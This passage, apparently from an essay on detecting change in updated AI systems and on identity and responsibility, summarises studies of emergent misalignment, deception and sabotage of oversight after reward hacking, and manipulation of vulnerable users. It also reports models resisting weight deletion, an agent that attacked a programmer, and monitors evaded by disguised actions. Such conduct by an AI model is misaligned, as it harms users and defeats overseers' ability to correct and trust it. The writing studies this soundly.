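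Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for language models. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it typically detected a compressed or watermarked copy of a model 77% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code from the way the model continued passages of Wikipedia, so training on one subject had changed the model's output on another. They tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

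Later tests are far more sensitive. Many services report the probability the model gave to each likely next token, and Chauvin and colleagues could use those probabilities to detect fine-tuning on a single example, with the one-letter prompt "x". They checked 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two would not give details. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, later detected changes without the probabilities by finding prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change in the model changes which one it outputs.

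A positive result from a more sensitive test is weaker evidence of harm. These tests cannot distinguish one more training example, which will rarely matter to anyone, from new hardware or a serious fault. Serious faults can also occur without any learning, as in 2025, when infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded its Claude models' replies for weeks before anyone detected them. Chauvin and colleagues recount in the later paper that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. A test for sameness is good for detecting a change, but somebody then has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

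### Repeating safety and fairness tests

Repeating the tests from before release comes closest to measuring what applicants, patients and regulators want to know. The shop chain's clearest evidence, the fall from 38 to 26 recommendations per 100 women, came from a repeated test. But repeated tests cover only the conduct somebody thought to check, and fine-tuning can change conduct that seems unrelated to the training.

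In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. A customer who fine-tuned a model on code and then repeated only the coding tests would miss this change.

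*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers, and tested the resulting models on 44 prompts. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

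Most of these training sets were artificial and deliberately wrong. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on natural text written by people and found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks did not produce broad misalignment, although it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. The shop chain's update is therefore unlikely to make its ranking tool broadly misaligned, but the firm should also test behaviour it did not mean to change.

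Even a broad test can mislead if it gives only one overall score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They compared each model with itself before fine-tuning and left out questions on the subject of the training. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had become worse. The overall rate could stay the same while toxic language fell and discrimination rose.

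Other researchers doubt that the effect is as well established as it first seemed. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless preferences also gave misaligned answers. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) met the usual definition of misalignment, while an earlier study had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. Either harmless data can cause misalignment or the usual test partly measures something else. Domingues and colleagues reduce this doubt by training control models on the same prompts but with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so in their experiments at least, the bad answers seem to have caused it.

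Repairs are also hard to judge. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery, but much of it came from a difference in the length of the training answers. After matching the lengths, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. A restored score therefore does not prove that the model is the same as the released version. The repaired model has had two rounds of training since release and may respond differently to a third.

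Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern associated with toxic characters, which sometimes became stronger before the 44 prompts revealed any misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related patterns in four open models. Artificially strengthening just one of them caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Checking for these patterns requires access to the model's internals, which most operators do not have.

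### Harm to a small group of users

A system may behave badly only towards certain people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2% from hints in their descriptions, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and encouraged only them.

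Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave this model about the same scores as before training. Even a test with realistic users could easily miss the harm. A random sample of 100 users contains, on average, two of the vulnerable 2%, who barely affect an overall score, and about 13% of the time it contains none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Adding safety examples during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. In another setting, a model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

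The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training on ratings can produce, but not how often this happens. The following spring, the GPT-4o update showed that real ratings could help make a widely used model sycophantic, though there is no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users. Measurements of change should therefore test behavior toward vulnerable groups separately and include conversations like those the system has been learning from.

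### Many small updates

The hardest changes to notice are the ones that come in small steps. Suppose that each update changes 2% of a system's answers, chosen at random and independently of earlier updates. The chance that a given answer survives one update is 0.98, so after n updates

share changed at least once = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each update changes the answers to a random 2% of test questions, about 33% of the answers will have changed at least once after 20 updates. Some will have changed back, so fewer will differ from the released version's answers. If every question has two possible answers, the share that differs after n updates is (1 − 0.96ⁿ) ÷ 2, or about 28% after 20 updates.

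| Updates since release | Differs from the previous version | Changed at least once | Differs from the released version (two possible answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 17% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 28% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 44% |

Real updates are rarely independent. The total change will be lower if they keep affecting the same borderline answers, and it will reach 40% after 20 updates if each affects a different 2% of answers. In every case, a reviewer who compares each version only with the one before sees a 2% change, less than the 2.8% that Chen and colleagues got by running one version of GPT-3.5 twice. Twenty updates take the shop chain nearly two years at one a month, but they take about four days at Cursor's pace of one every five hours.

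Drift in one direction is just as easy to miss. The shop chain's rate for women fell by 12 percentage points over 24 monthly updates, an average of half a point per update. To detect a half-point fall with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), the firm would need results for about 70,000 women from each of the two months compared. To detect the full 12 points, it would need results for only about 120 women from each of the first and last versions. Halving the difference quadruples the number required, so a chain that compares each month only with the previous one could find nothing wrong for two years.

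Automatic monitors can also miss slow drift. In their hourly checks, Chauvin and colleagues compared each run of 24 samples with the 24 before it and reported only sudden jumps. This works well for catching a company that swaps one model for another overnight, but a slow drift would move both sets of samples together.

Comparing a version with its predecessor still helps to show which update caused a problem. But to determine whether the system is materially different, the firm has to compare the current version with the released one, because that is the one it tested. If the firm runs a full new test after a year, it can also compare later versions with the one it tested then. A quick check that the new version is no worse than last month's isn't enough to make the new version a baseline. Each time the firm treats it as enough, the baseline moves a little further from anything the firm has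 properly tested.

The firm therefore has to keep a working copy of the released version, or at least its answers to a fixed set of prompts. A working copy is better because the applicants change too. At Jobindex, women's share of the top recommendations rose even though nobody had retrained the model. If the shop chain runs this month's applications through both the old and the new version, any difference comes from the tool, not from who applied. The hotel group still has a suitable copy because it switched its updates off.

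### A benchmark for an agent's stated identity

An agent that keeps a name, a purpose and a set of rules over months may no longer fit the description its operator gave it. In September 2026, Zhao and Zhao published a benchmark for this, PAI-Bench, in *Identity Is More Than Recall*. They write an "identity contract" for each agent, which sets out its name, the earlier agent it descends from, its mission, its values, its habits and who may change any of these. They store the contract in the agent's files and start a new conversation for each test.

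The 32 tests check whether the agent can recall the facts, describe itself, act on its values, resist attempts to rename it, and accept or undo authorised changes. Zhao and Zhao ran them on 16 invented identities with three OpenAI models, which gave 1,536 answers. The agents named their parent in all 48 combinations of identity and model when asked directly, but in only one when asked for a short description of who they were and where they came from. In a follow-up with eight identities, the number of descriptions that included the agent's name, parent and form of address for its collaborator rose from none to seven when the prompt explicitly asked for each item.

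An agent's account of itself is therefore poor evidence that it has changed, since a different question can produce a different account from the same files. The behaviour scores also depended on the grader. When two other AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, graded the same 768 answers, they gave identical grades to fewer than half, and their average scores differed by 12.5 percentage points. An operator who changed the grader between two tests could mistake a difference in grading for a change in the agent.

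Zhao and Zhao compared separate agents, each starting afresh with one of three models. They did not move an existing agent from one model to another, and they state that they did not follow one agent as it evolved. The benchmark measures how well an agent fits its contract at one time. To measure drift, someone would have to give the same agent the same tests at release and again after months of use. Perrier and Bennett (2025) recommend this in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, which calls for measuring agents' stability before, during and after deployment. Even then, an agent could fit its contract perfectly and behave badly if the contract was bad or did not mention the conduct in question.

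### What can support a finding of material difference

Anyone who finds that a system is materially different has to say which earlier knowledge about it no longer holds. The shop chain's tool no longer recommends 38 of every 100 women, as it did in the firm's fairness test, so that test no longer shows how the tool treats women. The firm's test of whether the tool can recognise a forklift licence may still be valid. A system can be materially different in one respect and unchanged in another, and a single figure for overall change would hide this.

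Good evidence that a particular behaviour has changed is a difference in that behaviour when the released and current versions are tested on applications like those the tool receives. The difference should be larger than that between two runs of the same version, and the testers should look at the affected groups separately. A large weight distance, a long list of updates or a low p-value can justify running this comparison but cannot replace it. A test that finds no difference does not show that there is none unless it included enough people to reveal a difference large enough to matter.

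Someone has to judge how large a difference matters, because statistics cannot determine it. With a million applicants, a fall from 38 women in every 100 to 37 would be statistically certain, yet the original test would still be a fair guide. A fall to 26 makes the test useless as evidence that the tool treats men and women alike. The firm and the chain would do best to agree on a limit before the updates begin, because afterwards each will have an interest in where it is set.

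The comparison also doesn't show what caused the change. To test whether the recruiters' corrections caused it, the firm could repeat the 24 updates on a copy of the released version, leaving out the corrections that marked applicants down for gaps in their work history. If the new copy recommended about 38 of every 100 women, those corrections would be the likely cause. If it still recommended about 26, the firm would have to look for another cause, perhaps in its own update software.

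## Whether the changed system is the same agent

Suppose the software firm runs the comparison and finds that the shop chain's tool now treats women materially worse than the released version did. The firm's lawyer might argue that the chain is therefore using a different tool, which the firm never sold and is not responsible for. Judging that argument requires a criterion of identity, a rule for deciding whether something that exists now is the same thing that existed earlier. Philosophers have long proposed such rules for ships, animals and people, and several have recently tried to write them for AI systems.

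### Six criteria and three test cases

The classic test case is the ship of Theseus. Sailors replace its rotten planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left, and most people are still inclined to call it the same ship. In the 17th century Thomas Hobbes added that if someone had kept the old planks and put them back together, there would be two ships, each with a claim to be the original.

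The ranking tool's 24 monthly updates replace it gradually, as the sailors replaced the planks. If the firm has kept the released version, the chain can restore it, much as the ship could be rebuilt from the old wood. Software can also be copied exactly. Suppose that after two years the chain sells its warehouses to a rival, which copies the tool and trains the copy on its own recruiters' corrections, so that the two versions begin to diverge.

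| What has to stay the same | After 24 monthly updates | Copied into two diverging versions | Released version restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken descent | Same tool | Both copies qualify, but they cannot both be the original | Descends from the released tool, but not from the one it replaces |
| Weights | New tool after the first update | One tool until someone retrains either copy | The released tool is back |
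| Function (ranking applicants) | Same tool | Both copies qualify | Same tool |
| Character or aims | New tool, if marking down career gaps is part of its character | Both qualify until their habits differ | The released tool is back |
| Memory | Barely applies, because the tool stores no notes | In a system with notes, both copies start with the same ones | In a system with notes, two years of them are gone |
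| Legal record | Same tool, if the contract covers updates | Depends on which copy the contract names | Same tool |

Sameness of weights is the easiest criterion to check, but it makes every update a new tool, so Cursor would have a new coding model every five hours. It would also make the hotel group's unchanged copy and the firm's stored copy one tool, because their weights are the same, although either company could delete its copy without affecting the other. Both problems arise because weights, considered apart from any computer, are only a list of numbers. Someone can replace the list with another, but the list itself cannot change. The philosopher David Chalmers objects on similar grounds to identifying an AI agent with its model, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?*.

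Descent accounts well for gradual replacement but poorly for copying. If the original tool is identical to both the chain's copy and the rival's copy, then the two copies must be identical to each other. They are not, since one can be running while the other is switched off. Saying that descent preserves identity only when there is no branching would avoid this contradiction, but then someone could end the existence of the chain's tool by making a copy in another city, without touching anything in the chain's offices. Commercial software also branches from the day it goes on sale. The firm sold copies to the chain and the hotel group at once, so under a no-branching rule neither of them ever had the tool that the firm tested.

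Having the same function is too loose a test, because every rival product also ranks applicants. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a stricter rule. Systems at two different times are the same system if and only if they have the same function, are subject to the same commitments (on accuracy or fairness, for example), and keep those commitments to the same level. In Ferrario's simplest example, the only commitment is accuracy of at least 90%. The level is 1 when accuracy is above 90%, 0.5 between 70% and 90%, and 0 below 70%, so small fluctuations within one of these ranges don't make it a different system.

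Suppose the ranking tool's only commitment is to recommend women at no less than 0.8 of the rate for men. If the men's rate stays at 40 and the women's falls steadily by half a point a month from 38, then after n months

ratio = (38 − 0.5n) ÷ 40

This reaches 0.8 after 12 months. On Ferrario's criterion, the tool would survive its first year of updates, but the thirteenth update would replace it with a numerically different tool.

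The rule's merit is that it depends on things applicants care about, but it gives odd results when we count machines. Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting machines of different design in one warehouse and deems them identical as long as they meet the same commitments equally well, while admitting that the management finds this hard to accept. The rule is also unclear about repairs. In another of Ferrario's examples, engineers replace the faulty model in a fitness app and restore its original performance. Ferrario concludes that the old app did not persist, and compares it to a watch that becomes a different watch when someone takes it apart and reassembles it. Yet the formula compares only the start and end states, which match. It seems better to read Ferrario's criterion as a careful definition of when a tool is materially different, which it can be while remaining the same tool.

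The legal record would be the easiest criterion for an auditor to apply, but the parties can change it at will. The firm could give the tool a new product number without changing anything else.

### What theories of personal identity add

The criteria of memory and character come from theories about people, as does the link between identity and accountability. In 1694, John Locke called "person" a forensic term, a word for assigning actions and their merit. On his view, someone is the same person as an earlier one if her consciousness extends back to the earlier person's thoughts and acts, which most readers take to mean that she remembers them. She is accountable for those acts and no others. Locke thought human law already worked this way, "not punishing the mad man for the sober man's actions". David Shoemaker recounts this history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal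 Identity and Ethics* (2005).

Thomas Reid replied to Locke with the case of a brave officer. A boy of ten steals apples. At forty, as an officer, he steals an enemy standard and remembers the apples. At eighty, as a general, he remembers the standard but has forgotten the apples. By Locke's rule the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. Later followers of Locke therefore require only an overlapping chain of strong connections from each stage of a life to the next. They count intentions, beliefs, goals and character as connections, along with memories.

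In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit stressed the difference between direct psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and the chain they form over time. Direct connections come in degrees and usually weaken with time, while a chain either spans a whole life or does not. The ranking tool has no memories or intentions, but its versions are related in a similar way. After many small updates, each version is close to the one before it, but the first and last are far apart.

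In Parfit's best-known argument, a surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into a different body, and the two people who wake up both have his memories, intentions and character. He cannot be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. So, strictly speaking, he has not survived. But this is hardly like dying, because both people have nearly everything he would want from survival. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity, and that this connection can hold to a greater or lesser degree and to more than one person.

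The same approach makes the copying case much less puzzling in practice. If an auditor discovers that the ranking tool was already unfair before the chain sold its warehouses, she has reason to examine both copies, especially the one that has changed less, and she doesn't need to decide which is the original.

Division is also a problem for Locke's rule about accountability. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes a bank robber who divides in two after the crime. Both survivors remember it, think it was justified and intend to spend the money. Neither is identical to the robber, yet it would be strange to say that nobody can now be blamed. One reply is that two people shared a body until the split, but then the number of robbers in the bank depends on whether a split happens later. A simpler reply is that responsibility requires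 a past action to be one's own in some suitable sense, which does not require identity.

Gradual psychological change from one person to another is not enough to make the later person responsible for what the earlier one did. If a brain tumour gradually turned Johann, who was immoral, into Sebastian, whose psychology was completely different, most of us would hesitate to blame Sebastian for what Johann did, even though each day's psychology developed from the last.

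In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, Shoemaker (2007) concluded that different practical concerns may be related to identity in different ways. Looking forward to a future experience seems to depend on a psychological relation. Compensation may depend on a biological one, since an adult can be owed something for an injury she suffered as a fetus, before she had any psychology. Moral responsibility depends on whose action it was. Gurba (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

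The plural view fits the ranking tool well, whether or not it is true of people. Whether the firm's fairness test is still valid depends on how similarly the two versions behave. Tracing a fault to its source requires knowing how one version was derived from the other, while enforcing a service contract requires reading the contract. The chain can review the rejected applications because it has the files, which it would have whether or not the tool was the same.

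### Weights, running instance or persona

For chatbots and other language-model agents, philosophers disagree even about which individual might stay the same. The model looks too spread out to be one individual, because it serves millions of conversations at once. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each chip also works on other people's conversations.

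In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares this entity to an online shopping cart. No single machine holds the cart, but it is real enough, and the customer can return and find her things there. Chalmers would allow the entity to survive a change of model mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say it ends when the model changes.

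Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting individual, only an illusion of one. Keeling and Street (2026) report his argument that several models may help produce a single character. Birch also holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and he thinks this is too little to make a continuing mind.

Beckmann and Butlin tested this last point. As a language model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and draws on them later. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, altered the stored results for the model's own earlier turns by about 15% without changing the transcript, and asked ten times who it was. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a language model. The experiment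 is small and they call it preliminary, but it suggests that more than the transcript carries over from one turn to the next.

They also take seriously the possibility that the individual is a persona, a stable set of values and traits that a model can adopt. On one version of this view, a chatbot that starts as a helpful assistant and drifts into claiming to be conscious has been replaced by a new individual mid-conversation. A similar case is Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his head. Friends said he was "no longer Gage", yet hardly anyone believes he literally became a different man. Gage also kept his memories, and the chatbot still has access to everything that happened before the drift, which favours the view that each is a single individual whose character has changed.

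Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, distinguishes more sharply between a character and the individual that has it. A reader may recognise a reply as typical of the chatbot Claude, much as a listener recognises a guitarist's style in an unfamiliar solo. But recognising the character does not identify the individual, because another model can imitate Claude's style and Claude can drop it on request.

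Asking the system whether it is still the same agent does not help. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers depended on the self-description researchers had given them. Models that had learned to regard themselves as a whole agent, including its tools, rejected the deletion of their weights in 19% to 70% of responses. In four of the five models tested, the rate was lower than when the same model regarded itself as its weights.

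### Two proposals that move identity out of the weights

Engineers who build long-lived agents need a rule they can apply, and two groups each published one in 2026. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) consider robots that keep learning after delivery, and ask, "is this still the individual we authorized, and can anyone prove it?" They define the robot's identity by a document they call a boundary contract, which sets out what the robot is for, what it may not do, what powers and skills it has, which bodies it may use and who may update it. A computer turns the text into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.

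The robot may learn freely within the contract, and a log records each change while the contract's code stays the same. If the robot needs wider powers, a new body or another supplier's model, the operator has to sign the change, and the amended contract receives a new code on a public record. A monitor checks the effects of each action the robot proposes and blocks any that fall outside the contract. If an update goes wrong, the operator can restore an earlier signed state. Since the code can change during one robot's life, the robot's identity over time depends on the unbroken record of signed changes rather than on the code alone.

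In a software test with 32 disguised forbidden actions, a monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75% of them through, while one that traced what each action touched let none through. Qin and colleagues point out that tracing works for a restricted set of actions and that nobody has solved the problem for open-ended ones. They know of no robot that has spent its whole working life under such a scheme. They also put the same 24 questions to two rival models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and got identical answers, so an operator who relied on those questions could not have told whether a supplier had swapped one model for the other.

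The shop chain's tool would still count as the authorised individual, because two years after release it reads and scores applications as it did on the first day, with no new powers. The contract could specify a minimum ratio between women and men, but a monitor that checks one action at a time would miss a breach, because the ratio only appears over many rankings. The scheme is designed to show what a machine is allowed to do and who allowed it, and it can do this even for a machine that has become unfair.

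Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, deal with software agents that work for someone over months. (The same pair wrote the PAI-Bench tests of an agent's stated identity.) They define the lasting part of an agent at time t as

P(t) = (I(t), M(t), B(t))

I is the record of the agent's identity, M is its memory and unfinished work, and B is its "body", meaning its code, standing instructions, tools and policies. The language model, the software that runs it, the computer and the chat app are replaceable. I, M and B may change too, as long as each version has a traceable history and the right person approved the change.

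To move an agent, the operator stops the old copy from taking work, cancels its authority to act, and saves its state. The operator then checks the saved files, connects the new model and services, loads the files, and lets the agent resume once everything matches. Zhao and Zhao moved an agent between two systems, Codex and Muse, and it completed all five round trips on the first attempt. They claim continuity only in this functional sense, and the new model may write differently or be worse at the job.

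If someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same name and the same memories, and nothing inside either one can settle which is the continuation. Zhao and Zhao settle it with an external counter that goes up with each move, and only the copy with the current number has authority to act. A rogue copy with working passwords could still ignore the counter. One copy therefore counts as the agent because the people in charge decide that it does, and someone looking for the "real" original would miss this.

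On this account, MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, did not become a new agent each time its operator switched to another company's model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly holds that an agent may keep its individual history when the underlying model changes. But the instruction file was part of MJ Rathbun's identity or body, and its operator could not say who or what had altered the file. An agent with no traceable history fails Zhao and Zhao's test, in this case because of the operator's record-keeping.

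One of the two proposals requires a signed amendment to the robot's contract for a switch to another company's model, while the other treats the switch as a change of equipment. Both hold that a system keeps its identity when learning changes its weights. Neither is much use to the firm's lawyer, because under both a system can retrain every month and remain the one that somebody authorised.

### The argument from changed identity

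The lawyer's argument can be set out as follows:

1. A firm answers only for the thing it released.
2. The changed system is not the thing it released.
3. Therefore the firm does not answer for the changed system.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second is true if identity requires the same weights, and also on Ferrario's criterion once the ratio falls below 0.8. It is false if identity depends on descent, function or the contract. Even if the lawyer is right about the second premise, the first still needs a defence, and it is much weaker.

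People are ordinarily responsible for the consequences of their actions, including the effects of processes they start. If a gardener plants bamboo along a fence and its shoots crack the neighbour's terrace ten years later, we would still hold her responsible, even though none of those shoots existed when she planted it, because she chose a plant that spreads and did nothing to contain it.

Locke's rule concerns the identity of whoever is held accountable, which here is the firm, not the ranking tool. The rule would matter if the firm had become a different firm, but it gives the lawyer no reason to make the firm's accountability depend on whether the tool is still the same.

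A defender of the first premise could appeal to the widely held principle that one is responsible only for one's own actions. Parents and accomplices seem to be exceptions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that the parent is responsible for letting the child act or for bringing her up badly, and the accomplice for helping. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) rejects the principle, arguing that a person can be morally responsible for an action without having performed it. Neither view helps the lawyer. Even if the firm is responsible only for its own actions, it designed the update before the tool had changed at all, and that design trained the tool on recruiters' corrections with no check on how women fared.

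The first premise also has an implausible consequence when combined with some of the views about chatbots. If the individual a user talks to begins with the conversation, then OpenAI has never released any of the individuals its customers talk to, and it would not be responsible for anything they said, even if the weights had stayed the same since release.

There is still a good case for something like the first premise. It is unfair to make a firm vouch for a system it has never seen or tested. Without some limit on responsibility, Moonshot would answer for whatever Cursor's training and Cursor's users made of its model, and anyone who published weights would answer indefinitely for every stranger's version of them. Under a rule based on identity, firms would know in advance where their responsibility ended and could insure themselves accordingly. Whoever changed a system would also have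 a strong reason to test the result, since nobody else would be answerable for it.

These are reasons for having a limit, but a change of identity is the wrong place to set it. Suppose a consultant removes a small filter that hid career gaps from the model. By nearly every criterion the chain still has the same tool, but the consultant has made it unfair and should answer for that. If instead the firm replaces the entire model overnight through its own update service, the chain may well have a new tool the next morning, and the firm is as responsible for it as for the old one. In both cases it matters who made the change and what they could have known about its effects.

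The lawyer also has to say exactly what the firm released. If it released only a set of weights, the second premise becomes true within a month, but the first is hard to believe because the firm also supplied the update. If it released a tool together with a procedure for retraining it, the first premise is more reasonable, but the second is false because a tool that has learned from its recruiters is what the firm sold. No single description of the product makes both premises plausible in the shop chain's case.

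The argument is stronger when someone outside the firm makes the change. If a consultant had retrained the tool for the chain, against the firm's instructions and without its help, the firm could fairly say that the tool was no longer its product. But it could make the same defence without mentioning identity, by saying that somebody else had retrained the tool. The firm cannot say that about the monthly updates, and it would do better to argue that it could not have foreseen what the recruiters would teach its tool.

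## Whether unpredictable learning releases the developer

The software firm can argue that it is not to blame for what the tool learned, because it could not have known which applicants the recruiters would mark down. Matthias made a general version of this argument about machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and philosophers have disputed it ever since.

### The argument from lost control

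According to Matthias, a person must have control over something to be responsible for it. She has to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between different actions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer hands control to the operator through the manual, which describes how the machine behaves in normal use. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

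Sometimes nobody has enough control. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm. Her signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks no one is responsible for the loss and society bears the cost.

Matthias then imagines that the vehicle learns. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and later avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it now falls into a hole, no command from the technician sent it there. The programmer can reply that the program was sound and that the vehicle acted on pictures it collected after landing. In another of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In a third, a robot dog that has learned to save its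 battery by galloping runs into a child.

The argument has four steps:

1. We can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do.
2. A machine that learns in use acts on rules it acquired after release, from people and surroundings that its maker and operator can neither predict nor control.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over what it does.
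4. So we cannot justly hold either of them responsible for it.

Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. He mostly treats law and morality together, so he means the gap to cover both.

The loss of control is greater for some kinds of learning than for others, and Matthias describes four kinds of system. Symbolic systems store what they learn as written facts and rules, which a person can read and correct. Neural networks store it in their weights, which nobody can read directly, although a tester can still try the trained network on examples. If a network learns by reinforcement while in use, it keeps changing after the test, and because it learns by trial and error, its maker has to permit some errors. Genetic programs come from a process that varies and selects pieces of code, so no person has written them. Autonomous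 agents act where their makers cannot see them, so a maker may not hear of a fault until much later.

By this account, the ranking tool is a fairly easy case. Its weights change once a month and stay fixed in between, so the firm has weeks to test each version, while Cursor has about five hours. MJ Rathbun, the agent that may have rewritten its own instructions, partly resembles a symbolic system because its operator could read the instruction file and delete a line. But the operator could not foresee exactly how the language model would act on the remaining instructions.

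Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise a learning machine, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them. He rejects the idea of having an expert confirm every diagnosis by a system that detects lung cancer, since the system is meant for places that have no expert. *From coder to creator* (2009) repeats the point, citing such machines' better sensors, speed and memory. But checking every decision is only one way to keep control. The firm could not have checked each ranking, yet anyone could have used a spreadsheet to compare the monthly figures for men and women. The third step of the argument is therefore too quick to infer a lack of control over the whole pattern from the unpredictability of single acts.

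### The decision to release the system

People are often to blame for harm even though they lacked control when they caused it. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too impaired to avoid it. We still blame him, because he chose to drink and knew, or should have known, how alcohol affects driving. Philosophers call this tracing, which means basing blame on an earlier time when the person had control and could reasonably be expected to know the likely results.

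Tracing leads back to the firm's decision to sell a tool that learns from recruiters with no check on the results. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the same point about a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less power over such decisions.

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. The points are separate if we consider only the half hour the executive waited on the 34th floor. But a complaint about that wait is partly a complaint about the sale, because the wait resulted from somebody selling the building a lift that learns by making mistakes.

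In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) builds a fuller theory on the idea that people delegate tasks to machines. One of her examples is a care home where robots help residents stand up, adapting their pressure and speed to each person. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter attributes the harm both to whoever delegated the task on the spot and to those who designed and approved the robot for it, even though none of them foresaw it. In her view, they are also to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on other people.

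Perhaps nobody is to blame in the care home case, since the makers had a good purpose, sparing staff heavy work and helping frail people to stand, and had consulted physical therapists. The shop chain's case looks worse because the update only saved recruiters some time, and a simple monthly comparison would have removed much of the risk to women with little effort.

In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) object to tracing on the grounds that knowing something may go wrong does not by itself make a person responsible when it does. Someone who goes on holiday knows she might be mugged, but if she takes due care and is mugged anyway, she is not responsible. The comparison is imperfect, because the traveller risks only herself, while the firm puts job applicants at risk for its own profit. But a careful driver also puts other people at risk, and we don't blame her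 for every accident. A developer must answer for its decision to release a learning system, but whether it is to blame for a particular harm depends on what it could foresee and what it did about it.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

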